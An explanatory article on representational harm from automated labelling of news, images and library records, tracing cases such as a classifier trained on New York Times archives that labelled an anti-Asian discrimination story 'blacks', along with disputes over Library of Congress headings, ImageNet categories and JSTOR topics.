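# Representational harm from automated labelling of news and media

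## What automated labelling does and what counts as representational harm

Automated labelling uses software to attach words, phrases or ratings to news articles, pictures, videos and readers' comments. A label, or tag, may name a topic, such as "elections" or "classical music". It may also be a rating that marks a comment as abusive or a page as unsuitable for advertisements, or a short description of a photograph for readers who cannot see it. Newspaper staff and librarians did this work by hand long before software took over much of it. Readers seldom see the labels, but they help determine which stories a search returns, which comments disappear and which article comes up next.

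Representational harm is harm to a social group's standing caused by how others describe its members or leave them out. Automated labelling can cause it by attaching an insult to a picture, repeating a stereotype, or filing a story about an attack on a group under a heading that omits the group. Often the software learned the offending label from an older list of categories, older journalism, or the people who prepared its training examples, and nobody chose it for that particular item.

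### One article through a labelling system

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Fox News published an article about anti-Asian discrimination. When researchers later ran it through a program that assigns topics to news stories, the program labelled it "blacks". Bhargava, Jespersen and colleagues traced how that happened in *Impacts of Racial Bias in Historical Training Data for News AI* (2025). The program is part of a tool for studying news coverage, and no newsroom was using it.

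The automated labeller could choose only from a fixed list, its label vocabulary. Its builders took the 600 most frequent labels from the New York Times Annotated Corpus, a collection of articles from 1987 to 2007 that the newspaper's staff had labelled by subject. "Blacks" was the 52nd most frequent. The collection also had Asian-related labels, but staff had used them too rarely for the top 600, so the labeller could not apply them to any article, whatever its subject.

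The training examples came from the same collection. The annotators, the people who labelled these examples, were newspaper staff, some working in the late 1980s. The builders turned text into numbers using word vectors computed from Google News. A word vector is a list of numbers based on the words that appear near a given word, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The builders used these vectors and the staff's labels to train a classifier, a program that scores how well each label in the vocabulary fits an article. Training adjusts the program until its scores match, as closely as possible, the labels people gave to the examples. An article can get several high scores or none.

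The last setting is the threshold, the score a label must exceed to be applied. The research tool displays labels that score above 0.2. The Fox article scored 0.35 for "blacks", mainly because it contained the word "racism". A CNN article on the same subject scored 0.04 and was labelled as health coverage. The Fox result is a false positive, a label applied where it does not belong. A threshold of 0.4 would have prevented it, but would also have hidden the label on every correctly labelled story that scored between 0.2 and 0.4.

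The error's effect depends on who uses the label. A researcher counting stories about Black Americans would include the Fox article. An archive or search engine would return the article for the wrong query and hide it from someone looking for coverage of Asian Americans. Recommendation software uses topic labels to match stories to readers. Moderators use ratings to find comments to remove, and advertisers use them to decide which pages may carry their advertisements.

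Many newer systems use a language model for part of this work. For *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), three research assistants sorted 250 segments of television news into twelve topics. The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-4o label a far larger set from written instructions, and trained a neural network to label segments at scale. They measured the network by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of its labels that were correct with the share of all correct labels that it found. The network scored 0.714 on 43,452 segments labelled by GPT-4o and 0.620 on the 250 labelled by the assistants. It reproduced GPT-4o's labels better than the assistants' labels, although the human-labelled sample was small and may have been harder.

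Researchers can also label text without training a separate classifier. In *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 403 headlines about a measles outbreak in Bangladesh from a written codebook and five examples. Wang, Barocas and colleagues point out in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) that an image tagging system picks from predefined labels, while a captioning system can generate any word. That makes the captioning system's harms much harder to foresee.

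### Where older prejudice gets in

Past prejudice can enter through the vocabulary, through the annotators' judgements and through the text itself.

A vocabulary determines in advance what a system can label. The news industry shares one called Media Topics, first released in 2010 by the IPTC, a London-based body of news agencies, publishers and their suppliers. It now has over 1,200 terms in 13 languages and language variants, according to IPTC's *Media Topics*. It grew out of an older list, from which it took its 17 top-level headings. Before adding a term, an IPTC working group considers whether member organisations are likely to cover the topic regularly, and whether general reference works such as Wikidata already include it. These rules are sensible for a list that journalists have to scan quickly, but they also tie the vocabulary to existing coverage. A community that member organisations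 have ignored will therefore find it harder to get its own term.

The IPTC revises the list every few months and marks outdated terms as retired. A classifier whose vocabulary came from a closed archive is not updated in this way. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, illustrated how fast categories can date with the example of Facebook, which went from two genders to fifty-six in the four years to 2017. *On Ingesting Kate Crawford’s “The Trouble with Bias”*, an account of Crawford's talks by the software company Domino, also records the general point that classification "is always a reflection of culture".

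Annotators use their own judgement, and the instructions they receive can shift it. *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (Field, Blodgett and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 79 papers on race and language software. In one experiment it describes, annotators were less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive if the researchers told them which variety of English the tweets were probably in. In another, feminist and anti-racist activists labelled tweets differently from paid crowd workers. Researchers still have to settle disagreements over labels. The human coders for *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* disagreed about where neutral headlines ended and positive ones began, so the researchers merged the two categories. Their codebook also counts any figure for deaths or cases as amplifying risk, even if the headline has no threatening words. These choices have nothing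 to do with prejudice, but a few people made them once and they then applied to every item.

The text is the hardest of the three to inspect because there is so much of it. A classifier learns which words occur together in its training corpus (the collection of texts or images used to train it), and older newspapers associated some groups with crime or poverty and left others out. *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (2026) describes the conversion of historical newspapers into billions of tokens, the word fragments on which language models train. It includes a warning about racism, sexism and colonial attitudes in the collection. The compilers kept the newspapers in their original form, as a historian would want. The warning is not evidence of harm in any particular labelling system, but the project shows that old journalism is still being prepared as training data for new models.

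The design of the model matters as well. Field and colleagues mention a comparison of 200 programs for detecting sentiment, entered in one competition. The programs were given the same training data, but the amount of gender and race bias varied between them. Entrants could add outside data, though, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of design from the effect of the added data.

### Allocational and representational harm

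"Bias" is a poor word for these problems because statisticians already use it for estimation errors and unrepresentative samples. In 2017, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach presented a paper, *The Problem With Bias*, that distinguished the problems by the harm they cause. Crawford made the same distinction that year in a lecture at a leading machine-learning conference.

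Allocational harm (Crawford's word was "allocative") is the unfair loss of money, work, services or opportunities. Crawford's example was a bank whose software keeps refusing mortgages to women. Crawford said in the lecture that representational harm occurs when systems "reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity" (quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*), and added that this can happen whether or not anyone loses a resource.

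Representational harm can lead to other harms, such as the loss of a job. Crawford cited a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney, who found that searches for names associated with Black people brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who sees such an advertisement when looking up an applicant may decide not to hire them. Crawford held that associating Black people with crime would be harmful even if no employer ever saw the advertisements.

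Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, suggest that image and language software is less prone to allocational harm because people do not typically use it to distribute opportunities. This reasoning applies less well to news than to photo albums. If an advertiser's software rates articles about a minority as unsuitable, for example, the publisher loses income, which is an allocational harm. The rating also treats the group as a subject that respectable companies avoid, which is a representational harm. The two harms need different evidence because the publisher can count its lost income, but no financial record shows the group's loss of standing.

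Katzman and colleagues define "standing" more precisely. They hold that a labelling system causes representational harm when it helps to reproduce a harmful social hierarchy, by casting some groups as inferior and confining them to subordinate positions. This is narrower than giving offence, so an unflattering label on a bank or a football club does not qualify, because it reproduces no such hierarchy. More recent work has kept the idea of hierarchy and tried to specify the mechanism. Corvi and colleagues proposed in 2025 that representational harms are the real-world effects of particular things a system does with words. Their proposal leaves open whether harm requires a change in someone's beliefs.

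### Reifying, stereotyping, demeaning, erasing

Katzman and colleagues identified four types of representational harm from software that tags images, without claiming that the list was complete. The types also apply fairly easily to text.

Reifying means treating a socially made grouping as natural and fixed. Software that sorts everyone in a news photograph of a polling-station queue into "man" or "woman" does this by assuming that gender is visible and that there are only two genders. Labelling race raises the same problem. The US census treats Hispanic as an ethnicity and not a race, but Field and colleagues note surveys suggesting that two-thirds of Hispanic people consider it part of their racial background. A news archive with a single fixed field for race would label many of them in a way that conflicts with their own view of their race. The IPTC's sports codes, which mark events as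 "male", "female" or "mixed", are less open to this criticism because they record how organisers divided a competition and don't sort people by appearance.

Stereotyping means applying an over-general belief about a group that keeps the group in a lower position. For example, researchers have found image taggers that systematically applied the label "nurse" to pictures of female doctors. If a newspaper's picture desk relied on such a tagger, it could archive photographs of female surgeons under "nurse", and an editor searching for surgeons would then find mostly men.

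To demean a group is to present it as less worthy of respect. The best-known case is from 2015, when Google Photos tagged a picture of Black people "gorillas". The word and the picture were each harmless, but pairing them was demeaning because racists have compared Black people to apes for centuries. A less obvious example, closer to everyday news work, would be software tagging a photograph of a religious wedding "costume", which treats the clothes as fancy dress. A system can also demean a group by applying labels of praise, such as "beautiful", less readily to pictures of that group than to pictures of others.

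Erasing means failing to recognise a group, or its part in what is described. Katzman and colleagues imagine a picture of women marching for the vote that is tagged "people", "walking" and "street". All three tags are accurate, but they leave out that the marchers are women and that they are making a political demand. A tagger's vocabulary can also cause erasure. If it includes words for Christian objects but none for a menorah, the tagger will never label a menorah, however good its classifier is.

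### When a label overrides what people call themselves

Sorting people into groups by appearance also takes the decision about how to identify away from the person in the picture. In 2022, Wang and colleagues listed five types of representational harm, the first of which was "denying people the opportunity to self-identify". They credited the list to Katzman and colleagues' work on image tagging. When that work appeared in 2023, with all four of the 2022 authors among its co-authors, the list had only four types and self-identification had a separate section.

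Katzman and colleagues define representational harms as harms to the standing of a group, not to specific individuals. These harms therefore affect every member of the group, including people who never appear in a labelled picture. By contrast, when software imposes an identity on a particular person, usually without their knowledge or consent, it takes away some of that person's autonomy.

When the Olympic diver Tom Daley spoke publicly about his relationships, newspapers labelled him gay, although his statements at the time suggested bisexuality. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) cite this coverage in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* as an erasure of Daley's orientation, noting that they rely only on those public statements. The label wronged Daley individually, but if newspapers label bisexual people this way generally, bisexuality starts to disappear from the news, and a classifier trained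 on those newspapers will reproduce the error.

Katzman and colleagues accept that link. They write that a pattern of imposed identities can produce any of the four group harms, and also allocational harm, since labelling people as members of a group can expose them to surveillance, violence or the loss of a job. The distinction is still useful in practice because a person whom a caption misgenders has a complaint without having to prove a pattern, even if the software makes that mistake once in a million pictures.

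### Labels that are right, wrong or missing

Under a definition based on hierarchy, accurate labels can still cause representational harm. Researchers found that some image taggers tended to describe men by profession and women by appearance. Even if every tag is correct, Katzman and colleagues count this pattern as stereotyping, because it presents work as the important thing about men and looks as the important thing about women. A tagger selects a few of the hundreds of true things that could be reported about any photograph. If an official of either sex is smiling at a lectern, "official" and "smile" are both accurate, and a system that chooses between them differently by sex adds a difference that isn't in the photographs. If the photographs themselves differ, with men at their desks and women at parties, the tags are a fair record of lopsided photography. Telling these cases apart requires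 comparing many pictures. Even then, the obvious remedy of equal labels for every group can hide real differences in how people live.

Many wrong labels do not affect any social group. The television classifier in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* scored 0.620 against human judgement, so it must mislabel many segments. If it files a budget story under elections, the researchers' counts become less accurate, but no one's standing is harmed. An ordinary error can still be part of a harmful pattern. Any image tagger may occasionally miss a cooking pot, but one that misses pots mainly in pictures from poorer countries is failing to recognise how some people live.

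The Fox article falls somewhere between these cases. The label "Blacks" was wrong, though it insulted nobody in the story. It presented racism as a subject that belongs to Black people and left Asian people out of an article about discrimination against them. Bhargava and colleagues describe the label as functioning partly as a general "racism detector". Erasing is the closest of the four types, but the case also involves some reifying and doesn't need to be assigned to just one type.

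Missing labels are harder to assess, since almost every possible label is missing from almost every article. Liu and colleagues offer the most careful test so far. They say erasure occurs when an output that ought to reflect a certain body of knowledge gives some target less emphasis than an alternative output would, and the alternative would do less to reproduce an unjust pattern. Anyone who alleges erasure must therefore specify six things: the target, the output, the knowledge it should have reflected, a better alternative, how the actual output plays down the target, and the social or historical pattern that makes this matter.

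The CNN article that was labelled as health coverage is a good test case. The target of the erasure is Asian people as the objects of discrimination, and the place is the article's set of labels. The missing information was in the article. A better output would add a label for Asian Americans or for discrimination against them, and the actual labels play the subject down by presenting the story as one about health. The vocabulary had no Asian-related label, but Liu and colleagues allow the better output to be one that the system could not have produced. The sixth item is harder to establish because it requires evidence that news media have a record of overlooking anti-Asian discrimination, which the labels alone cannot provide. Liu and colleagues found that studies of erasure are commonly weak on this point, often mentioning "power structures" without naming who holds power over whom.

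The test also excludes some omissions. A summary that leaves out a person's nationality erases nothing if the article never gave it. A missing "tennis" label on a tennis report leaves a gap in the archive, but the gap does not continue any unjust pattern.

### Political slant and biased reporting

Some software labels articles as left, centre or right. People often dispute these labels, but usually over something other than representational harm. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), a study in which people judged an AI's political labels on news articles, one participant disagreed with a label because the article discussed a policy of President Biden's "in a manner of just reporting factual news". The participant was objecting that the software had confused the subject of the story with the writer's opinion. Such a mistake may lose a publisher readers or trust. It does not by itself lower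 the standing of a social group in the sense Katzman and colleagues intend, although party supporters who feel that software treats them with contempt might well dispute what counts as representational harm.

An error in labelling political slant can also be a representational harm. Bhargava and colleagues had the impression, from what they call a subjective reading, that articles with high scores for "blacks" leaned mostly to the left. If a program for detecting political opinion learned the same association, it could mark plain reports about Black Americans as partisan, and so label the group's ordinary concerns as one side's opinion.

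The prejudice in a news item may come entirely from people, since editors choose which events to cover and reporters choose the words before any software runs. Liu and colleagues give the example of a news summary that ends "He then died in an officer-involved shooting" rather than the plainer "police officers shot and killed him". If the original article stated outright that the police killed the man, the summarising software obscured that fact and caused the harm. If the article used the vague phrase throughout and never stated who fired, the software repeated the reporter's wording, perhaps to more people. That may still do harm, but an engineer who "corrected" the summary would be adding a claim that the article did not make. The first step in any such case is therefore to check the original item, to see whether the label added something, dropped something or passed it on.

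### Which systems count as deployed

A deployed system is one that the public, a publisher, an advertiser or researchers actually use, rather than a model built only for an experiment. Google Photos is deployed as a public product. The New York Times classifier is deployed in a research tool, so its errors can distort studies of the news even if no newspaper reader sees them. Wang and colleagues examined an image-captioning program that was a leading research model of its day. They were trying out ways to measure harm, and stated that they were not conducting an audit, which is a systematic test of a system's outputs for a stated kind of failure. Their results show what a captioning model of that period could do, but not how often people saw such captions in a newspaper.

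Publishers want this kind of automation. In the survey for the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026), 97% of respondents called back-end automation important, and 64% called it very important. The category covers transcription, copy-editing help and automated metadata, including topic labels. The report also describes automatic alt text, the written description of a picture for people who cannot see it, as widely adopted. The institute invited the 280 respondents, senior figures from 51 countries and territories, and does not present them as a representative sample. Their answers also group labelling with other tasks, so they do not show how many newsrooms label stories automatically or how often the labels are wrong.

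## How lists of permitted labels carry older prejudice

Someone has to choose a list of labels before anyone can automate the labelling of news, books or pictures. More training cannot make up for a label missing from that list, such as the Asian-related one that the Fox News article needed.

Builders of automated labelling systems often borrow their list of permitted labels from a library, a dictionary or a newspaper's index. They also inherit old decisions about which groups get a name, what that name is and which larger heading it belongs under. Librarians argued over such decisions long before software applied labels, and their disputes are unusually well documented.

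### Berman's complaint about library headings

The Library of Congress first published its subject headings in 1909, and libraries in many countries now use them. A subject heading is a standard phrase that cataloguers attach to every book on a subject, so that readers who find one can find the others. David Haykin, then head of the Library's subject cataloguing, wrote in 1951 that a heading should be the one readers will look under. But readers differ, and the librarian Joan Marshall argued in 1977 that the Library's imagined reader was "American/Western European, Christian, white, heterosexual, and male" (quoted in Knowlton, 2005, *Three Decades Since Prejudices and Antipathies*).

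Sanford Berman, who became head cataloguer of a county library in Minnesota, went through the list heading by heading in his 1971 book *Prejudices and Antipathies*. Some entries were plainly hostile, such as the headings "Yellow peril" and "Jewish question" and the link from "Gipsies" to "Rogues and vagabonds". Berman's remedy for "Yellow peril", quoted in *Contra Berman* (Durusau, 2010), was to cancel the heading and not keep it even as a cross-reference (a pointer from a discarded heading to the current one).

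Other faults lay in which groups the list singled out. "Intelligence levels" had subdivisions for just five groups: Chinese, Javanese, Jews, Negroes and Shilluks, a people of South Sudan. The list also had "Jewish criminals" and "Negro criminals", but no matching headings for other groups. Even if cataloguers had used both headings accurately every time, the catalogue would still have tied crime to two minorities. Berman suggested dropping the adjectives or adding more groups. The Library added more, including Irish American, Catholic and Vietnamese American criminals, but in 2003 Knowlton found no heading for white criminals.

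Knowlton compared Berman's proposals for 225 headings with the list as it stood that year. The Library had made 88 of the changes almost exactly as Berman suggested (39%) and another 54 in part (24%), and had left 80 headings as they were (36%). Some of those 80 reflect a difference of opinion rather than prejudice, such as whether "Poor" needed a link to "Capitalism". But Knowlton found a lasting habit of treating Christianity as the default, so that a religious heading with no qualifier meant the Christian version.

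Some of Berman's reviewers replied that biased headings merely reflected biased books. That may well explain how a heading such as "Jewish question" got onto the list, but it is a weaker reason for keeping it. Cataloguers must also file later books that attack the old ideas, so a history of antisemitism would be filed under a phrase that antisemites favoured. Many librarians objected for a more practical reason, the labour of changing all the catalogue cards. Computerisation made changes much simpler from 1986.

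### What happened to "Illegal aliens"

In 2014, students at Dartmouth College came across the heading "Illegal aliens" while doing research and asked the Library of Congress to replace it with "Undocumented immigrants". The Library at first refused, on the grounds that standard legal dictionaries used "illegal aliens" and that the two phrases were not synonyms, since some people under the heading have documents and some do not intend to settle.

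In March 2016 the Library changed course and announced that it would use "Noncitizens" and "Unauthorized immigration". Roll Call's *Library of Congress to Stop Using Term ‘Illegal Aliens’* (2016) reported that about 6,900 catalogue records would be revised, and quoted a spokeswoman who said thousands of local libraries rely on the Library's resources. C&RL News' *Washington Hotline* described the proposal as part of a routine update of nearly 100 outmoded headings. Within weeks of the announcement, Representative Diane Black of Tennessee introduced a bill to block the change. Lawmakers then directed the Library to keep the heading consistent with the wording of federal law, according to a Library statement in American Libraries' *Conscientious Cataloging* (2020), and the change stalled.

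The Library dropped the heading "Illegal aliens" in November 2021. It kept "Noncitizens" from the earlier plan but paired it with "Illegal immigration" instead of "Unauthorized immigration". Senators Ted Cruz and Mike Braun objected that the decision had everything to do with "a progressive preference to control language" (infoDOCKET, *ALA Welcomes Removal of Offensive Illegal Aliens Subject Headings*, 2021). *Seeking Approval, Confronting Objectivity* (Bailund, Tomaras and colleagues, 2026) cites librarians who want the word "illegal" removed from the replacement too.

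The new headings apply the word "illegal" to the act of immigrating rather than to the person. A notice from the Federal Depository Library Program, *Discontinuing Use of the Subject Headings "Aliens" and "Illegal Aliens"*, gives the example of a government report on estimating the legal status of foreign-born people. Cataloguers replaced its old heading, "Illegal aliens" subdivided for American statistics, with two headings, one for noncitizens and one for illegal immigration. Under Library of Congress instructions for its children's headings, any work on people who migrate without meeting the legal requirements gets both, so many of the same books still have a heading that contains "illegal".

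Both sides had a point about the old heading, which was an established legal term but also named a group of people by an offence. A phrase can be standard in law and still lower the standing of the people it describes. The Library kept the phrase as a cross-reference, so someone who types it still reaches the right books. Berman refused to allow this treatment for "Yellow peril", but it helps people who search old texts, because they need the words those texts used.

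Politics can also speed up a change. On 27 August 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call Lake Ontario "Lake America". The Library scheduled the new heading on 3 September, allowed no public comment and approved it on 11 September. In ACRLog's *Library of Congress* (2026), Violet Fox, a cataloguer at Northwestern University, contrasts those eight days with the Library's usual slowness; changing the heading "Illegal aliens" had taken more than five years. The Library's stated reason is that it follows the federal board that standardises place names. Although renaming a lake demeans no social group, every library that takes its headings from the Library now has the new name, unless it has the staff and software to override it, and so would any classifier built on the current list.

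### Subjects without a heading

Missing headings are harder to notice than insulting ones, which are at least visible on the list. Cataloguers who propose a new heading must show that a work they are cataloguing needs it, and since 2017 the Library's manual has also required "neutral (i.e., unbiased) terminology", without defining "neutral". Bailund and colleagues reviewed the Library's published reasons for rejecting headings between July 2005 and December 2024, looking for appeals to neutrality. The rejected proposals include "White flight", the departure of white residents from racially mixed areas. Bailund and colleagues argue that the preference for neutrality has kept many concepts of prejudice out of the vocabulary, or hidden books about them under vaguer headings.

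The rejection of "Water scarcity" in 2008 complicates that argument. The Library turned the heading down because it required a judgement about how much water is enough, and told cataloguers to keep using "Water-supply". The preference for neutral terms thus extends well beyond race and sex, and a rejection is not in itself evidence of hostility to a group. The effect on a group can still be severe, because racism is hard to describe in words that take no position on it. When the Library accepted "Blackface", it cut from the definition the statement that such portrayals are usually meant to insult people of African descent. It also moved the heading from under "Racism in popular culture" to under "Impersonation", so readers browsing the hierarchy now find blackface listed as a kind of performance.

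The list does improve. In 2021 the Library replaced "Evacuation and relocation", its phrase for what the United States did to Japanese Americans during the Second World War, with "Forced removal and internment". In 2023 it replaced "Slaves" with "Enslaved persons". Large gaps remain, though. *Classification as Colonization* (Olson, 2025) cites research by Rachel Fischer which found that Library of Congress vocabularies overlap with only about 25% of the LGBTQ+ identity terms in the Homosaurus, a specialist list. A general list will always have fewer terms than a specialist one, so the figure does not prove prejudice. A classifier restricted to the general list still could not apply the other three-quarters, however often they appeared in an article.

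### From a dictionary to photographs of people

ImageNet, a research collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures, took its labels from WordNet, a database of English that psychologists at Princeton University began building in the 1980s. WordNet groups synonyms together and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that "surgeon" comes under "doctor" and "doctor" under "person". Like any thorough dictionary, it includes slurs and insults because people use them.

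The computer scientists who launched ImageNet in 2009 searched the web for pictures to match WordNet's nouns and paid crowd workers to check that each picture fitted its noun. The workers could reject a picture, but their job did not include removing nouns. This procedure is reasonable for kinds of dog, but with words for people it turned a record of how words are used into claims about individuals. For example, it took the word "loser", which WordNet only defined, and applied it to the people in particular photographs.

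Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen drew public attention to these folders in *Excavating AI* (2019). They found categories such as "kleptomaniac" and "bad person", and a picture of a child in sunglasses under "failure, loser". Their online demonstration, ImageNet Roulette, labelled photographs that visitors uploaded, using a classifier trained on the person categories. Its labels show what happens when a program has to describe a face using only this list. It was an art project, and its labels are not evidence of what any commercial product was doing.

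Members of the original ImageNet team then reviewed the categories. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2020) judged 1,593 of the 2,832 person categories unsafe, or 56%. Some were offensive in any context, such as racial slurs. Others were sensitive, such as those for sexual orientation or religion, which may offend when applied to a stranger's photograph even though the words themselves are inoffensive. Of the remaining 1,239 categories, the team considered only 158 possible to recognise by sight.

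Yang and colleagues attributed the trouble partly to WordNet's stagnant vocabulary and partly to the ambition to illustrate every category, including those that no photograph can show. A modern, polite dictionary would have fixed only the first of these. The damage was also narrower than the size of ImageNet suggests, because many researchers trained their programs on a subset of 1,000 categories, only three of which describe people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. (The failures of later picture taggers have other causes as well.)

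### "Men" as the first topic of women's history

JSTOR, a non-profit digital library of academic journals and books, uses software to assign topics to scholarship and shows those topics to its users. In 2018, while preparing a talk on early American women's history, the historian Sharon Block noticed that JSTOR had labelled several works in the field "Men". Block (2020) investigated why in *Erasure, Misrepresentation and Confusion*. JSTOR was then available at 10,215 institutions in 176 countries.

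JSTOR takes its topic labels from a thesaurus, which it assembled from 17 existing public and corporate vocabularies with help from a software company. Users could not see the thesaurus. According to JSTOR's support page, a term triggers a topic if it occurs at least three times in a text, an item can have up to ten topics, and the term's frequency determines how relevant the topic is. A staff member added that some of the rules were automatic and others written by hand. By this description, the system matched words against a list, unlike the news classifier, which learned from labelled examples.

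Block tested the description on Jennifer Morgan's 1997 article about how European travellers wrote about and drew African and Native American women. JSTOR gave the article nine topics. Block made her own approximate word counts and compared them with the topics JSTOR displayed in the summer of 2018.

| Word in Morgan's article | Approximate occurrences | JSTOR topic |
|---|---|---|
| women | 169 | none |
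| men | 23 | "Men", listed first |
| African | over 70 | none |
| African-American | 1 | "African Americans", listed third |
| mother, in all forms | 22 | "Mothers", listed sixth |
| race | over 20 | none |
| civility | just over 12 | "Civility" |

The counts show that JSTOR's published rule, applied to these words, does not produce these topics. "African-American" appears only once, in the title of a book cited in a footnote, and the rule requires at least three occurrences. The thesaurus may have treated other words in the article, such as "black", as synonyms for "African American". That would satisfy the rule, but the label would still be wrong for an article largely about women in Africa. Block could not check this because the thesaurus was hidden.

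In September 2017 another historian, Monica Mercado, asked on Twitter why "Men" was the first topic JSTOR listed for a well-known article by Linda Kerber about the rhetoric of women's history. JSTOR's taxonomy manager answered that topics depend on how often they appear, and that "Men" appeared 63 times and "Women" 25. Block counted "men" 55 times and "women" 361 times. The counting method may explain part of the gap. If the software matches the longest phrase first, it counts every "women's history" under a separate topic instead of under "Women". Neither Block nor JSTOR tested that possibility.

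In a later reply about why "Women" was missing, a JSTOR taxonomist wrote that staff had removed it as a topic "due to noise a few years ago", meaning that its matches were too vague to be useful. There is a case for dropping a label that would fit a large share of all articles, since it hardly narrows a search. But the same reasoning applies to "Men", which JSTOR kept, though the taxonomist said that JSTOR would probably remove it too. The date of the removal is unclear, because "Women" was still a topic on Kerber's article in 2017. Even so, the reply is good evidence that people had taken "Women" off the list of usable topics, and that its absence was not simply the result of a calculation from the text.

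JSTOR later changed some labels. By April 2018 it had removed "Women" from Kerber's article and added "Women's history" in fifth place, but "Men" was still the article's first topic in July 2019. Terri Snyder's review of early American women's history had "Women" as its ninth topic in April 2018 and as its first by July, after complaints on social media. The same revision removed "Native Americans" and "African American Literature". Block considered "African American Literature" inaccurate, but without the two labels no topic indicated that the article covered women who were not white. She last checked in July 2019, so her findings describe JSTOR as it was then.

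She found a similar pattern in books. Daniel Livesay's *Children of Uncertain Fortune* is about mixed-race Jamaicans who moved to Britain in the eighteenth century, and the word "mixed" occurs in it almost 800 times. JSTOR's most frequent topic for its chapters was "White people". Several chapters had the topic "Slaves", and none had a topic for race or for people of mixed descent. The Library of Congress had given the book ten headings, all including "race" or "racially mixed". A cataloguer who had some idea what the book was about did better with an old list than a word-matching program did with a newer one. JSTOR's errors therefore cannot all come from the age of its vocabulary. The terms its builders kept and the rules for applying them must have contributed too.

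Block goes further and suggests that JSTOR's algorithms privilege whiteness, and that using Wikipedia for information about topics may have introduced that site's biases. These are guesses, since she could not inspect the system and acknowledges that she knows little about how JSTOR built it. She gives no error rate. She examined works in her own field, where she had already noticed a problem, and did not compare them with a sample from another field, such as economics. JSTOR's word matching also made errors unrelated to race or sex, such as giving one article the topic "Bears" because it contained the phrase "to bear".

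Labelling an article about women "Men" is a representational harm even if women's history has no more errors than other fields. A reader will recognise "Bears" as a mistake on an article about the right to bear arms, but "Men" on an article about women looks plausible, particularly to students, for whom JSTOR promoted the topics. It also repeats an old habit of treating men as the subject of history and women as a special case. This kind of representational harm is erasing, because the articles mention women hundreds of times and the labels leave them out.

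JSTOR called its topics experimental and invited corrections. Its staff said they reviewed reports every week and updated the rules, and about 30 subject experts had volunteered to help with the vocabularies. Block objected that this left historians of women and race to find the errors one at a time, unpaid, in a service their universities already paid for.

### Language models and inherited headings

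A language model can write any heading, but libraries still want headings from an official list, because a catalogue works only if books on the same subject share the same words. In *SemEval-2025 Task 5* (2025), D'Souza and colleagues had teams use language models to choose subject terms for a German technical library's records from the official vocabulary of libraries in the German-speaking countries. They scored the systems largely on agreement with the terms that librarians had already chosen. This is a sensible test of accuracy, but it cannot reveal a fault in the vocabulary, because the correct answers come from the same list. A system would gain marks for reproducing a demeaning term wherever a librarian had once used it. The same problem arises with American catalogue records from before November 2021. Many use "Illegal aliens" as the heading, and a model trained on old copies will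 learn it unless someone updates them first.

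## A news topic classifier trained on New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007

A classifier trained on New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007 labelled a Fox News story about anti-Asian discrimination "blacks". It learned its labels from the newspaper's archive, and such labels can stay in use long after they were chosen. Bhargava and colleagues came across the "blacks" label in their own research and published an audit of the classifier in December 2025. They thought the label would sound antiquated to present-day readers and would seem to set Black people apart.

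Rewording the label would have been easy. The researchers wanted to find out what the classifier had learned to treat as evidence that the label fits, which is harder. A classifier can apply a politely worded label for equally bad reasons, and the polite wording makes people less likely to investigate.

### The archive and its labels

The New York Times Annotated Corpus contains over 1.8 million articles published between 1 January 1987 and 19 June 2007. According to The New York Times, library scientists labelled more than 1.5 million articles by hand, choosing from a controlled list of people, organisations, places and topics. Software labelled over 275,000, and the website's production staff checked the results.

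The label "blacks" appears on 22,332 articles, or 1.2% of the corpus. A separate label, "blacks (in US)", appears on 9,317 and was the 200th most frequent, so both were common enough for the classifier's list of 600. The US-specific label suggests that staff also used the general one for people elsewhere, such as South Africans under apartheid, but the audit does not cover this.

Over the two decades, staff used the label less and less, as reporters did the word "blacks". Bhargava and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 between the word and the label, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none. They give the figure beside a chart of use over time and do not specify whether it compares articles or years. If it compares articles, the label was close to a keyword match, since articles with the word usually had the label and articles without it usually did not. If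 it compares years, it shows only that use of the word and use of the label declined together.

The labels that staff most often combined with "blacks" were "blacks (in US)", "politics and government", "discrimination", "education and schools" and "elections". Of the articles labelled "blacks", 17.34% also had the label "discrimination" and 8.85% had "racial relations". The share of articles mentioning racism that had the label "blacks" matters more for the Fox error, but the audit does not include it. If most of them had that label, a classifier trained on Times articles would treat the word "racism" as strong evidence for it, whoever the victims were.

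The labelling was also inconsistent over time. Bhargava and colleagues cite 2013 work by Elena Mozzherina that documented the inconsistencies and reassigned labels by grouping similar articles. An article may lack the label only because a different person handled it in a different year.

### The classifier in Media Cloud

Media Cloud is a free archive of online news for researchers, run by a non-profit group and two universities. Roberts, Bhargava and colleagues (2021) confirm in *Media Cloud* that its software used Google News word vectors to give every English-language story topic labels modelled on those of the New York Times. They credit the method to 2017 work by Jasmin Rubinovitz of MIT's Media Lab.

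At that time Media Cloud collected roughly a million stories a day from about 60,000 sources around the world. An English-language story from Lagos or Delhi was therefore labelled with topics that staff in New York had drawn up for an American newspaper. Users could restrict a search to stories with a given label, so a wrong label could add a story to a researcher's dataset or exclude it. More than 4,000 people used Media Cloud in 2020, and 45 scholarly articles mentioned it that year. Those counts cover every use of the platform, so they do not show how many researchers relied on the topic labels.

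Media Cloud stopped applying the labels for reasons that had little to do with race. Media Cloud (2022) announced that it would close its main search tool and listed theme detection among the features it hoped to add to the replacement. Bermejo, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *Media Cloud 2.0*, report that the team switched off the old system in December 2023. They explain that it held so much metadata that it had become very hard to maintain. The new system stores a story's title, date, language, text and web address, but no topics. The audit came out after Media Cloud had retired the system that applied the label to incoming stories, so its findings concern a tool that researchers used for years but that is no longer current.

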